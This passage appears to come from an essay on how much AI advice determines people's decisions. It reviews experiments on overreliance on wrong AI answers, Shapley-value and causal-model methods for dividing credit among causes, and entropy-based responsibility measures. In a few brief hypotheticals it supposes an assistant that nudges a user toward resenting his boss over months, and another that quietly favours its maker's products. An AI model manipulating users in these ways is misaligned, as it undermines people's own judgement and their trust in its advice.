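Shaw and Nave pool their three experiments and classify 73.2 per cent of the cases in which people consulted a faulty AI as "surrender", meaning that they accepted its wrong answer. In another 19.7 per cent, people rejected the AI's answer and found the right one, and in 7.1 per cent they rejected it and were still wrong. The data don't show that everyone in the first group surrendered, because someone who had reached the wrong answer of 10p herself and then saw the AI agree would also be counted.

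The confidence results are harder to explain away. In the first experiment, people with the AI averaged 77 per cent confidence in their answers, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers did not report significantly less confidence.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Experiments that require an answer can't show whether advice leads people to decide when they would otherwise have held back. Lena can put off her mortgage payment until she knows more, but a confident recommendation might persuade her that she already knows enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and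 participants could always decline to answer. They chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with the model's wrong answers recorded in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The later experiments added paid versions, in which people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

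| Share of questions people declined to answer | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment's design, unpaid | 17% | 1% |
| The same, paid | 21% | 2% |
| With a reminder of the payment at each question: unpaid group | 32% | 2% |
| The same, paid group | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% |
| The same, paid | 39% | 7% |

The figures in the first two rows may be lower because people were asked about their confidence after each answer, which could have encouraged them to guess. In those rows, payment did not reliably change how often people declined. With reminders, payment raised that rate by 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment, but they found no evidence of this in any experiment. Most of the AI's effect remained when people were paid.

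The third row gives a minimum for how many responses the AI changed. Without the AI, 28 per cent of responses were correct, 32 per cent were "I don't know" or similar, and 40 per cent were wrong. With it, 11 per cent were correct, 2 per cent were "I don't know" or similar, and 87 per cent were wrong. Access to the AI therefore turned at least 47 in every 100 responses into errors. Most of those would otherwise have been "I don't know" or similar, but at least 17 would have been correct. In the unpaid version of the second experiment, the AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

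A judge–advisor experiment would have missed the admissions of ignorance, because it would have made everyone guess the turtle's colour first.

### What makes people resist

Payment helped people resist wrong answers even where it hardly affected how often they declined. In the version with reminders, the chance to earn money reduced AI use from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions and raised accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent. Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined payment with immediate feedback on each answer. People given both rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 per cent in the group given neither. Because payment and feedback came together, we can't tell from the experiment whether people tried harder or learned that the AI was often wrong.

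When Shaw and Nave allowed 30 seconds per puzzle, people followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as before, 72 per cent of the time compared with 75 per cent. But those who rejected a wrong answer were much less likely to find the right one. The time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to solve the puzzles themselves more than it increased their reliance on the AI.

The mammogram experiment suggests that expertise partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. In Musso and Kappes's investment experiments,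 by contrast, people who distrusted AI moved just as far toward its advice, perhaps because they saw the advice whether they wanted it or not.

Explanations don't reliably protect people from an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis over conventional resources. But the trial's result concerns overall accuracy, which can improve even if a doctor accepts all the AI's wrong advice, as long as the AI is wrong rarely enough.

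### Failed checking or a reasonable bet

This last possibility is the main objection to treating overreliance as a sign of lost autonomy. If Maya always follows her pharmacist, her rate of overreliance is 100 per cent, even though deferring to him is her best policy. Shaw and Nave accept this objection and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

The objection applies to the film questions. In the paid experiments, answering was worthwhile whenever a person thought she was more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with the AI in the second experiment were on average about 74 per cent confident, so most of them had good reason to answer, given what they believed. Their beliefs were badly wrong, but only because the researchers had chosen questions that this model couldn't answer. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6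 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so a person following one of those models would have been much more likely to be right.

A series of cases can show whether someone made a reasonable bet or stopped thinking, which a single mistake can't. Suppose Tom and Irene each use an assistant to process 100 expense claims, and it makes ten mistakes. In five of them, the receipt on the desk plainly shows a different amount. Nothing available to them would reveal the other five. Tom follows all 100 recommendations. Irene follows 95 and rejects the five that the receipts contradict.

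Irene and Tom both follow wrong advice, and the assistant's share of the causes of their decisions is very high. But Irene relies on the assistant only as long as she has no clear reason not to, which is how Raz thinks people should treat a legitimate authority. Tom would apparently follow it even if he had a clear reason not to. In a month when the assistant made no visible mistakes, their records would be identical, so no measure of its share in their decisions would distinguish them. One way to find out which people are more like Irene is to plant a mistake that they are able to notice.

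One measure of this sensitivity is how often people follow right advice minus how often they follow wrong advice. The puzzles suit this purpose because anyone can check the answers. For example, if the ball cost 10p, the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. The table shows the results from Shaw and Nave's experiments for puzzles on which people consulted the AI.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
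|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Without payment and feedback, people barely distinguished right advice from wrong, so they look more like Tom than Irene. In the last row, though, many people could tell the difference when they had a reason to try. Someone who doesn't check a puzzle that earns her nothing may only be saving effort, and might check her mortgage carefully. Still, even people who could earn money and had seen the AI make mistakes followed more than half of its wrong answers.

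Low sensitivity is better evidence of lost autonomy than a high share, at least on accounts of autonomy that require competence, such as Buijsman and colleagues'. But it matters whether the insensitivity lasts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement. An hour of puzzles can show overreliance but not overdependence. The wrong-advice test would also miss Colin's case, because the remark about his mother was true.

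For many personal decisions, researchers can't plant a wrong recommendation because no recommendation is wrong. They might instead use advice that goes against the person's values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, did something similar with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. They measured each person's values and offered three AI advisors to choose from. The most popular advisor, chosen 40 per cent of the time, reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. So a person who follows advice against her measured values may have wanted to hear the case for the other option, rather than failed to notice the conflict.

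A personal decision can still rest on a factual error. A researcher could give people an invented mortgage, with a statement that lists a charge for early repayment, and have the assistant tell half of them that there is no charge. The researcher would not have to decide how much debt Lena should be comfortable with. The experiment would show whether people in her position read the statement, and whether they change the payment when the statement contradicts the assistant.

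## Dividing one decision among its causes

Randomised experiments show how much an AI changes people's answers on average. To calculate the AI's share of a single decision, someone has to describe how the causes of that decision worked together and then choose a rule for dividing the credit. Because of the way causes combine, reasonable descriptions and rules often give different fractions, so the share depends partly on which ones are chosen.

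### Bricks and mortar

Some effects can be divided neatly among their causes. Sober (1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Physicists have a separate law for each force, so they can calculate each force's effect and see which is larger.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explains why many effects can't be divided among their causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares the mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing about who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it makes no sense to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event.

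Psychology textbooks often use a rectangle to show that a result can't always be divided among its causes. *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles* (Tredoux, 2019) traces the comparison to Donald Hebb, who wrote in 1958 that asking how much heredity contributes to intelligence is like asking how much the width of a field contributes to its area. A field of 3 metres by 4 metres covers 12 square metres, but we can't say which of them came from the width.

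In the weighted average used earlier for Lena's two advisors, each recommendation adds its own amount to the final figure, like a brick. Many decisions are more like the field, where the effect of one cause depends on another. Advice to leave a job has no effect on someone who loves it, and an unhappy person may stay for years until somebody advises her to leave.

The usual way to avoid the problem is to study differences between cases. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability* illustrates this with two groups of rectangles. In one group, the areas differ because the lengths differ, and in the other because the widths do. We could similarly ask how far AI advice explains why some people quit their jobs and others stay.

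Lewontin objects that a cause's measured contribution depends on the population. Suppose people quit if and only if they are unhappy and an assistant approves. In a firm where 90 per cent of staff are unhappy, the assistant's approval raises the proportion who quit from zero to 90 per cent. In a firm where 10 per cent are unhappy, it raises the proportion from zero to 10 per cent, although the assistant works in the same way in both firms.

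The problem is worst for an advisor that everyone uses. If the assistant approves of quitting for every employee, its approval explains none of the difference between those who quit and those who stay, even though nobody would quit without it. This problem affects any measure that compares many decisions, including measures based on entropy.

### Owen quits his job

Owen will quit his job if he is unhappy there and either his AI assistant or his partner, Jess, approves. He is unhappy, both approve, and he quits.

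A *structural causal model* represents a decision like this with a list of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, Owen's decision has this equation:

quits = unhappy × max(AI approves, Jess approves)

"Max" means the larger of the two numbers, so one approval is enough. All three inputs are 1, so the result is 1 × max(1, 1) = 1. To find out what would have happened without the AI, we set its approval to 0, keep everything that doesn't depend on it the same, and calculate again. The result is 1 × max(0, 1) = 1, so Owen still quits. The counterfactual test therefore gives the AI a contribution of zero.

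By the same test, Jess contributed nothing either. But if neither had approved, Owen would have stayed, so they can't both have contributed nothing.

The Shapley value accounts for such backups. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. We imagine introducing the causes one at a time, note which one tips the decision, and repeat this for every possible order. These orders need not match the order of events.

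| Order of introduction | What tips Owen into quitting |
|---|---|
| Unhappiness, AI, Jess | AI |
| Unhappiness, Jess, AI | Jess |
| AI, unhappiness, Jess | Unhappiness |
| AI, Jess, unhappiness | Unhappiness |
| Jess, unhappiness, AI | Unhappiness |
| Jess, AI, unhappiness | Unhappiness |

Unhappiness tips the decision in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The AI and Jess each tip it in one, so they get 1/6 each. The shares add up to 1, causes with interchangeable roles get equal shares, and a cause that makes no difference in any order gets nothing. These properties are attractive, but they don't prove that a sixth of Owen's decision came from the AI, since the method would also give a share to Lewontin's mortar.

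### When Jess asked the same AI

Now suppose that Jess had no opinion of her own. She asked the same assistant the night before and passed on its answer without telling Owen where it came from. The model needs a second equation:

Jess approves = AI approves

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

quits = unhappy × max(AI approves, AI approves) = unhappy × AI approves

Only two independent inputs remain, unhappiness and the AI, so there are two orders. In each order, the input that comes second tips the decision, so each input gets 1/2. Removing the AI now also changes the decision, because Jess's approval disappears with it and 1 × max(0, 0) = 0.

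The AI's share has risen from 1/6 to 1/2, more than the 1/3 it would have if it had gained only Jess's old share. Before, either approval could replace the other, and only unhappiness had no substitute. Now the AI's approval has no substitute either, so unhappiness loses some of its share to the AI.

Owen can't tell these two situations apart, because he hears the same two approvals in both and the log of his conversation with the assistant is identical. The difference in the AI's share between them grows as he consults more people. If he hears approval from ten independent sources, including the AI, the AI tips the decision only when unhappiness comes first and the AI second, so its share is 1/110. If the other nine are all repeating the AI, its share is again 1/2.

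Jess might also agree with the assistant without copying it. If Owen's employer is close to bankruptcy, Jess and the assistant may have reached the same view from the same news. To distinguish this from copying, a researcher would need to change the assistant's answer and see whether Jess's changed too. Voting theorists face a similar problem when some voters follow others. *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008) uses causal information to estimate what would have happened if a person had voted differently, so that its measure can count an opinion leader's influence on other people's votes.

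*Path-specific effects* separate the routes by which one cause reaches a decision. To calculate one, we change the AI's answer along a single route and leave the other routes as they were. If we delete only what the assistant told Owen, he still quits because Jess approves. If we delete only what it told Jess, he still quits because of what it told him. If we delete both, he stays. Each route has an effect of zero, but deleting both changes his decision, so the two effects don't add up to the AI's total effect. They do show that correcting the assistant's advice to Owen wouldn't have changed his decision while Jess was still repeating the original advice.

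### How far back to trace

Owen's unhappiness has causes too. Suppose the assistant spent several months encouraging him to dwell on his boss's faults, and he would have stayed content otherwise. The assistant is then the only independent input left, and its share is 1, whatever Jess thinks.

Tracing further back can also reduce the AI's share. Suppose the assistant approved only because Owen told it how miserable he was. If we treat its approval only as an effect of his unhappiness, the decision is attributed entirely to his unhappiness and the AI's share is zero. But another assistant might have heard the same complaint and advised him to wait. If we count this assistant's readiness to agree with unhappy people as a separate input, the AI's share returns to 1/6.

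I would be wrong, then, to treat a chatbot that merely echoes its user as having no influence.

 
Its agreement matters whenever a franker advisor would have disagreed.

Most accounts of shared causation let the investigator choose where to stop tracing causes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, assume that we already know which part of the causal chain is relevant. To assess a driver's part in an accident, for instance, they ignore his partner's bad temper at breakfast, even though it made him drive less attentively. That is reasonable for a car crash, but in Owen's case, most of the AI's influence could have reached him through a conversation with his partner at breakfast.

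### Changing the baseline and the grouping

So far, whenever we removed the AI's approval, we replaced it with silence. Other baselines give different shares. Suppose Jess has made up her own mind, as before, and Owen drops the idea if anyone he asks objects.

| What replaces the AI's approval | Unhappiness | AI | Jess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| An objection | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
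| Approval from a careers adviser | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI would otherwise have objected, Owen quits only when he is unhappy and the AI approves, so those two inputs share the decision equally. Jess's approval gets no share because it can't overcome the AI's objection and isn't needed when the AI approves. If a careers adviser would have approved in the AI's place, Owen would have had an approval anyway, so only his unhappiness makes a difference.

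As with Lena's mortgage, the right baseline depends on the question. Using an objection from the AI as the baseline shows how much power it had to stop Owen, and using the careers adviser as the baseline shows whether consulting an AI changed what he did.

Shares also depend on how we group the inputs. Suppose Owen is unhappy because he is bored and badly paid, and would have put up with either alone. If we list boredom and pay separately, the AI's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12. In the version where Jess repeats the AI, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The share falls only because we have described Owen's motives in more detail, so someone could make an AI look less influential by making a longer list of its user's reasons.

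Grouping also matters on the advisor's side. Braham and van Hees describe three firms that each dump a different toxin into a river. Any one of the toxins would kill all the fish, and each firm's share is 1/3. One firm then takes over another's business and dumps both toxins. Counting by firm gives each of the two remaining firms 1/2, but Braham and van Hees think the larger firm should get 2/3, since the river contains the same toxins as before. They therefore calculate a share for each act and add up each firm's shares.

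If we applied this method to the assistant's two messages, one to Owen and one to Jess, each message would get 1/6, and the AI would get 1/3 in total instead of 1/2. Counting the messages separately would be sensible if the company behind the assistant could easily have sent one without the other, but if both came from a model that would have given anyone the same answer, it is better to count them as one input. Grouping inputs by who could change them seems the most natural way to judge whether a single advisor dominates a decision.

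### Whether causation comes in degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these fractions measures something real. Braham and van Hees think a suitable fraction can. They use a legal test that counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of events that was enough to produce the outcome. In their example, three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger when two could have managed it. None of the three was necessary, but each was a necessary member of a pair that would have been enough, so all three are causes. The degree to which each is a cause then depends on the number of such sets in which it is necessary.

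When Jess has her own opinion, three sets of inputs are enough to make Owen quit: unhappiness and the AI, unhappiness and Jess, or all three. Unhappiness is necessary in every set, the AI only in the first, and Jess only in the second, so their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Lawyers and philosophers more often count only sets with no superfluous members. This excludes the set of all three inputs and changes the shares to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Braham and van Hees reject that version because it can give perverse results. In their example, a committee's chair can pass a motion alone, while the other four members can pass it without the chair only if at least three of them agree. When everyone votes in favour, the rejected version gives the chair a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. Their own version gives the chair 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

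In *Cause and Context*, Kaiserman (2016) argues that causing something is all or nothing, but contributing to it comes in degrees. If Alice and Bob link hands around a tree, they surround it together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but if her arms are longer, she contributed more to surrounding it.

Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by dividing the probability of the outcome given that cause by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the causes that jointly produced the outcome. Suppose each of Owen's three inputs had an independent 50 per cent chance of occurring. Given that he is unhappy, he has a 75 per cent chance of quitting, because at least one of two advisors has to approve. Given only that the AI approves, the chance is 50 per cent. The AI's approval and Owen's unhappiness jointly caused him to quit, and the AI's contribution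 to that is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75), or 40 per cent. Unhappiness and Jess's approval also jointly caused him to quit, and the AI contributed nothing to that. Kaiserman does not combine the AI's 40 per cent and its zero into a single share.

On this measure, the AI's contribution depends on what it would have told other people. If it approved of quitting nine times out of ten, Owen's unhappiness would almost have guaranteed that he quit, and the AI's contribution would fall to 34 per cent. Its approval would be like the oxygen in a fire, which we seldom mention as a cause because it is nearly always there. The measure may explain Owen's decision fairly, but it would be poor at detecting an assistant that encourages everyone to quit.

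Sara Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio disagree about whether moral responsibility needs degrees of causation. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017) holds that we can't explain how causation bears on responsibility without a theory of how much each cause contributed. Sartorio's *More of a Cause?* (2020) argues that causation only seems to come in degrees, and that we can explain away the illusion. Sartorio's subject is war, and she notes that some theorists exempt civilians from attack because they contribute so little to the fighting.

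*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (2025), by Baron, Beebee and three colleagues, is the most recent attack on degrees of causation. The five philosophers imagine that one of them had the idea for the paper, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts matters for some purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions, but they think that asking who contributed most overall adds nothing.

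They also argue that no overall ranking of causes is possible. Causes can rank differently on different measures, such as how necessary they were, how nearly sufficient, and how close in time to the outcome. Arrow's theorem, a result about combining voters' preferences, shows that no method of merging such rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that if every ranking puts one cause above another, the merged ranking does too. Another is that no single ranking always decides the result.

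This argument is convincing against the idea that Owen's decision contains one true AI share. It is less convincing against a share that measures one stated thing, such as how often the AI tips the decision when silence is the baseline. Baron and colleagues recommend using the underlying features directly. They also find it plausible that one kind of cause can be stronger than another across a population, as smoking may be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. Their argument therefore doesn't count against average effects from randomised trials.

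### Responsibility between people and AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin apply causal models to responsibility in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They object that methods based on the Shapley value assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match our ideas about responsibility in joint work. They also argue that existing methods use the actual probabilities of outcomes and leave out what an AI system ought to have taken into account.

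Their alternative defines an action's blameworthiness as how much more likely it makes a bad outcome than a reference action would, or zero if it doesn't make the outcome more likely. They then reduce the blame if the action saved time or money.

The test used 5,863 chest X-rays and an AI that diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and otherwise referred the image to a "doctor", which was actually a stronger AI model. Accuracy, measured by a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.896 when the "doctor" read everything to 0.831 with the combined system. Of the 158 classified errors, the "doctor" working alone would have avoided 73. It would have made the other 85 anyway, and the AI had referred only two of those.

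Qi and colleagues hold the doctor responsible for the two referred errors, and the AI and the designers of its referral rule responsible for the other 156. In 83 of those 156 cases, a referral would have made no difference, but they still hold the AI responsible because it should have asked for help. That may be a good rule for designers, but it means this method doesn't measure what caused the errors.

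Their other test shows how much the baseline matters. They replaced one of two human essay graders with GPT-4 and measured how closely the combined grades matched the original ones. The agreement score was 0.478, so they put blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This can't be compared with the 0.065 drop in the X-ray test, because the baseline here is perfect agreement, while the baseline there was how well the "doctor" did alone.

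The complaint about the Shapley value is fair when the value is used to assign blame, but not when it is used to describe how causes combined. The value gives two-thirds of Owen's decision to his unhappiness, which nobody would hold responsible. Braham and van Hees also separate blame from causal contribution, and allow that a person who is only part of the cause may bear full responsibility.

More recent work traces influence through the conversation. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a method by Kim and colleagues that breaks a joint project into goals and smaller requirements, then follows the AI's direct and indirect influence on each from one message to the next. Their findings suggest that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on its details, which users don't always notice. A single figure for the AI's share of influence over the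 whole project would hide this difference.

Ye doubts that even a complete trace could settle who is accountable. A scientist reviewing a paper might take an objection from an AI, check it independently and be able to defend it. Another might submit the same objection without understanding it. The trace would show that both objections came from the AI, but only the first reviewer has judged the objection for herself. Nadia and Lena are like the first reviewer because they checked what their assistants told them.

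A defensible statement about Owen must therefore include its assumptions. For example, the AI's Shapley share is 1/2 if silence is the baseline, Jess was repeating the assistant, and Owen's unhappiness counts as one input that the assistant didn't cause. The ranking of causes may be more robust than the number. When Jess makes up her own mind and silence is the baseline, every rule described here ranks Owen's unhappiness above the AI, although the AI's figure ranges from zero to 40 per cent. Someone who claims that an AI dominated a decision should show that it ranks above the other causes under every model, baseline and grouping that fits the facts and the question.

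## Entropy measures of the human's share over many decisions

Using the Shapley value to divide credit for a single decision among its causes requires a model of how those causes worked together. With a long record of decisions, we can instead measure how well the AI's recommendations predict what the person does. If they predict it perfectly, the person seems to have added nothing. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer built their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model on this idea. It measures the *causal responsibility* of people who work with automation, such as control-room operators. Causal responsibility is a person's actual contribution to the outcome, rather than their official duties.

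### Measuring uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone learns it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result. *Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y.

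Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share as the uncertainty left in the outcome once the automation's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty in the outcome. When the person has the final word, the outcome is simply her decision:

human share = H(decision | AI's recommendation) / H(decision)

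The share is 0 if the recommendations settle every decision, and 1 if knowing them doesn't help us predict the decisions at all.

Suppose an AI recommends approving half of Priya's loan applications and rejecting the other half, and she departs from its recommendation at random one time in ten. She also ends up approving half, so the total uncertainty about her decisions is 1 bit per application. Knowing the recommendation reduces this to 0.47 bits, so her share is 0.47. Her share changes with how often she departs from the recommendation, as follows.

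| How often Priya departs from the AI | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 |

Someone who follows the AI nine times in ten still keeps nearly half of the share, for two reasons. She would agree with it on half of the applications by chance even if she ignored it. Entropy also measures how much we would still have to find out to know her decisions, and rare departures are hard to locate. To reconstruct 100 of her decisions from nothing, we would need the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. If we had the AI's recommendations and knew that she had departed from ten of them, we would only need to find out which ten. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten applications out of 100, so this would take about 44 questions. If she had departed only once, seven questions would be enough.

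The last row of the table is also correct, because someone who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends is as predictable from its recommendations as someone who always follows them.

The measure works badly when the AI's advice hardly varies. If the AI recommended approval every time and Priya still rejected one application in ten, its recommendations would not help us predict which ones she rejected. Both entropies would be 0.47 and her share would be 1, although she took the AI's answer 90 per cent of the time. The assistant that approved of every employee's quitting raised the same problem.

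### What a sensible person's share would be

The model can also predict how large the human share should be if a person uses the automation as well as possible. Douer and Meyer calculated this for an imaginary weapon system that labels objects as targets or non-targets while an operator decides whether to fire. They assumed that the operator and the system's designers cared equally about each kind of mistake, and compared how well the operator and the system could each tell targets from non-targets.

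The operator's share fell below 20 per cent when the system's ability to discriminate was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero when it was more than three times the operator's. When the two were equally able, the share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were very good and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor, because a poor system adds little to what the operator can already see. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human to approve each strike does not ensure that the human contributes much to the decision.

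A low share is therefore what we should expect from a competent person with a much better advisor, as with Maya and her pharmacist.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how closely real people match these predictions. (The paper misprints the numerator of the ratio, which should be the joint entropy of decision and recommendation minus the entropy of the recommendation, not of the decision.) In the first experiment, 60 students played factory quality inspectors who decided whether to accept or reject items, each represented by a rectangle. Rectangles for defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the same item. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a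 defective one.

For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that the best strategy without help would have been right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the others. Every student judged 100 items with each of two systems, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent.

| Student's accuracy unaided | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
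|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right except where a weaker student had a stronger system. Those students overestimated their own ability, so they contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. A second experiment with 30 students produced nearly the same gap, with a predicted share of 12 per cent and a measured share of 43 per cent.

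The second experiment also included a system that was just as good at telling defective items from good ones but was set to different priorities. It caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. The model predicted that students would rely on this system much less, with their own share rising to 73 per cent, and it rose to 85. The students had feedback after every item, so they could see that the system's red lights were often wrong. A person whose assistant quietly favours its maker's products would seldom have such feedback.

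After working with each system, the students rated how much they had used it and whether they could have done as well without it. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the average ratings correlated strongly with the measured shares (0.94). So people could tell in which conditions they had contributed more, although a seven-point rating can't show whether students with a 46 per cent share thought it was 46 per cent. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

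The students did better than participants in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, where people mistook ChatGPT's opinion for their own. Having two systems to compare and learning the right answer each time may have helped the students.

Outside observers seem to be worse judges of an operator's responsibility. In *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer calculated that an operator's share in handling a common fault at a dairy factory was 0, because the automation was so much more capable that the operator should always have followed it. Managers and others who were not in the operator's position assigned the operator much more responsibility.

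All these shares are averages over many decisions, and they assume that the person's habits and the system's quality stay the same. If Priya slowly relies more on the AI, a single figure for the year won't show the change. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals. Saad and Meyer, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, have since developed a version for decisions in which conditions change over time.

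### Predicting people from their own past

In ResQu, the person's share is whatever part of the decision the AI's output fails to predict. Two broader measures count only what the person's own past helps to predict. Both measure autonomy as self-determination and apply to anything that changes over time, including animals and simple programs.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth based his measure on *Granger causality*. One variable Granger-causes another if its past helps predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, turned this round. A system is "G-autonomous" if its own past improves predictions of its future beyond what outside variables can predict. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* gives a formula, which for one variable is:

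G-autonomy = ln (error variance using outside variables only / error variance using outside variables and the system's own past)

Suppose we predict Lena's monthly mortgage payments from an assistant's earlier recommendations and are typically wrong by £200. If adding her own earlier payments cuts the typical error to £100, the error variance falls to a quarter, so her G-autonomy is ln 4, or about 1.4. If her earlier payments don't help, it is ln 1, or 0. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth applied the measure to simulated predators and found that evolution increased their G-autonomy.

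Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a similar measure in *Autonomy* (2008), using entropy. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it as a difference between two uncertainties:

autonomy = H(next state | environment's past) − H(next state | environment's past and own last state)

For example, an assistant recommends a Thai or an Italian restaurant to Rosa every evening, choosing at random. She ignores it and alternates between the two. Someone who knows only the recommendations has 1 bit of uncertainty about tonight's dinner, and someone who also knows where she ate last night has none. Her autonomy is the difference, 1 bit. If she always followed the assistant, both uncertainties would be 0, and so would her autonomy.

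These measures suit habits and plans better than separate decisions. Priya's decision on the last loan has no bearing on whether she should approve the next one, so she could judge every application by herself and still score 0.

### Departing by the roll of a die

Suppose Tom, Victor and Grace each process 100 expense claims, and the receipts show whether each claim should be approved. An assistant recommends 50 approvals and 50 rejections, and is wrong about five of each. Tom follows every recommendation. Victor rolls a ten-sided die for each claim and does the opposite of what the assistant recommends whenever he rolls a zero. Grace works out each claim from the receipts before she looks at the assistant's answer, and she is always right.

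Tom's ResQu share is 0. Victor and Grace both have shares of about 0.47, because each departs from the assistant about ten times. Irene, who rejected only the five recommendations that her receipts contradicted, would get 0.29 on the same assumptions. Victor's measured autonomy from using a die is therefore higher than Irene's from reading the receipts.

Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure causal contribution, and that Victor did cause those departures. That is a fair defence, but it means the share alone can't show whether a person is exercising judgement. Douer and Meyer also assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so they count all the leftover uncertainty as the human's contribution. In practice, some of it will come from tiredness, slips and misread screens.

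The measures based on a person's past avoid the simplest form of this mistake. If Rosa tosses a coin every evening to choose a restaurant, last night's dinner doesn't help predict tonight's, and she scores 0. But if she tosses it on the first of the month and eats at the restaurant it selects until the next toss, she scores nearly 0.9 bits, even though the coin still determined where she ate.

### Reaching the same answer independently

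Now suppose the company improves the assistant until it makes no mistakes. Grace works exactly as before and doesn't consult the assistant until she has finished, but her answers now match its answers on every claim. Her ResQu share falls from 0.47 to 0, so she appears to have lost all her influence to the assistant.

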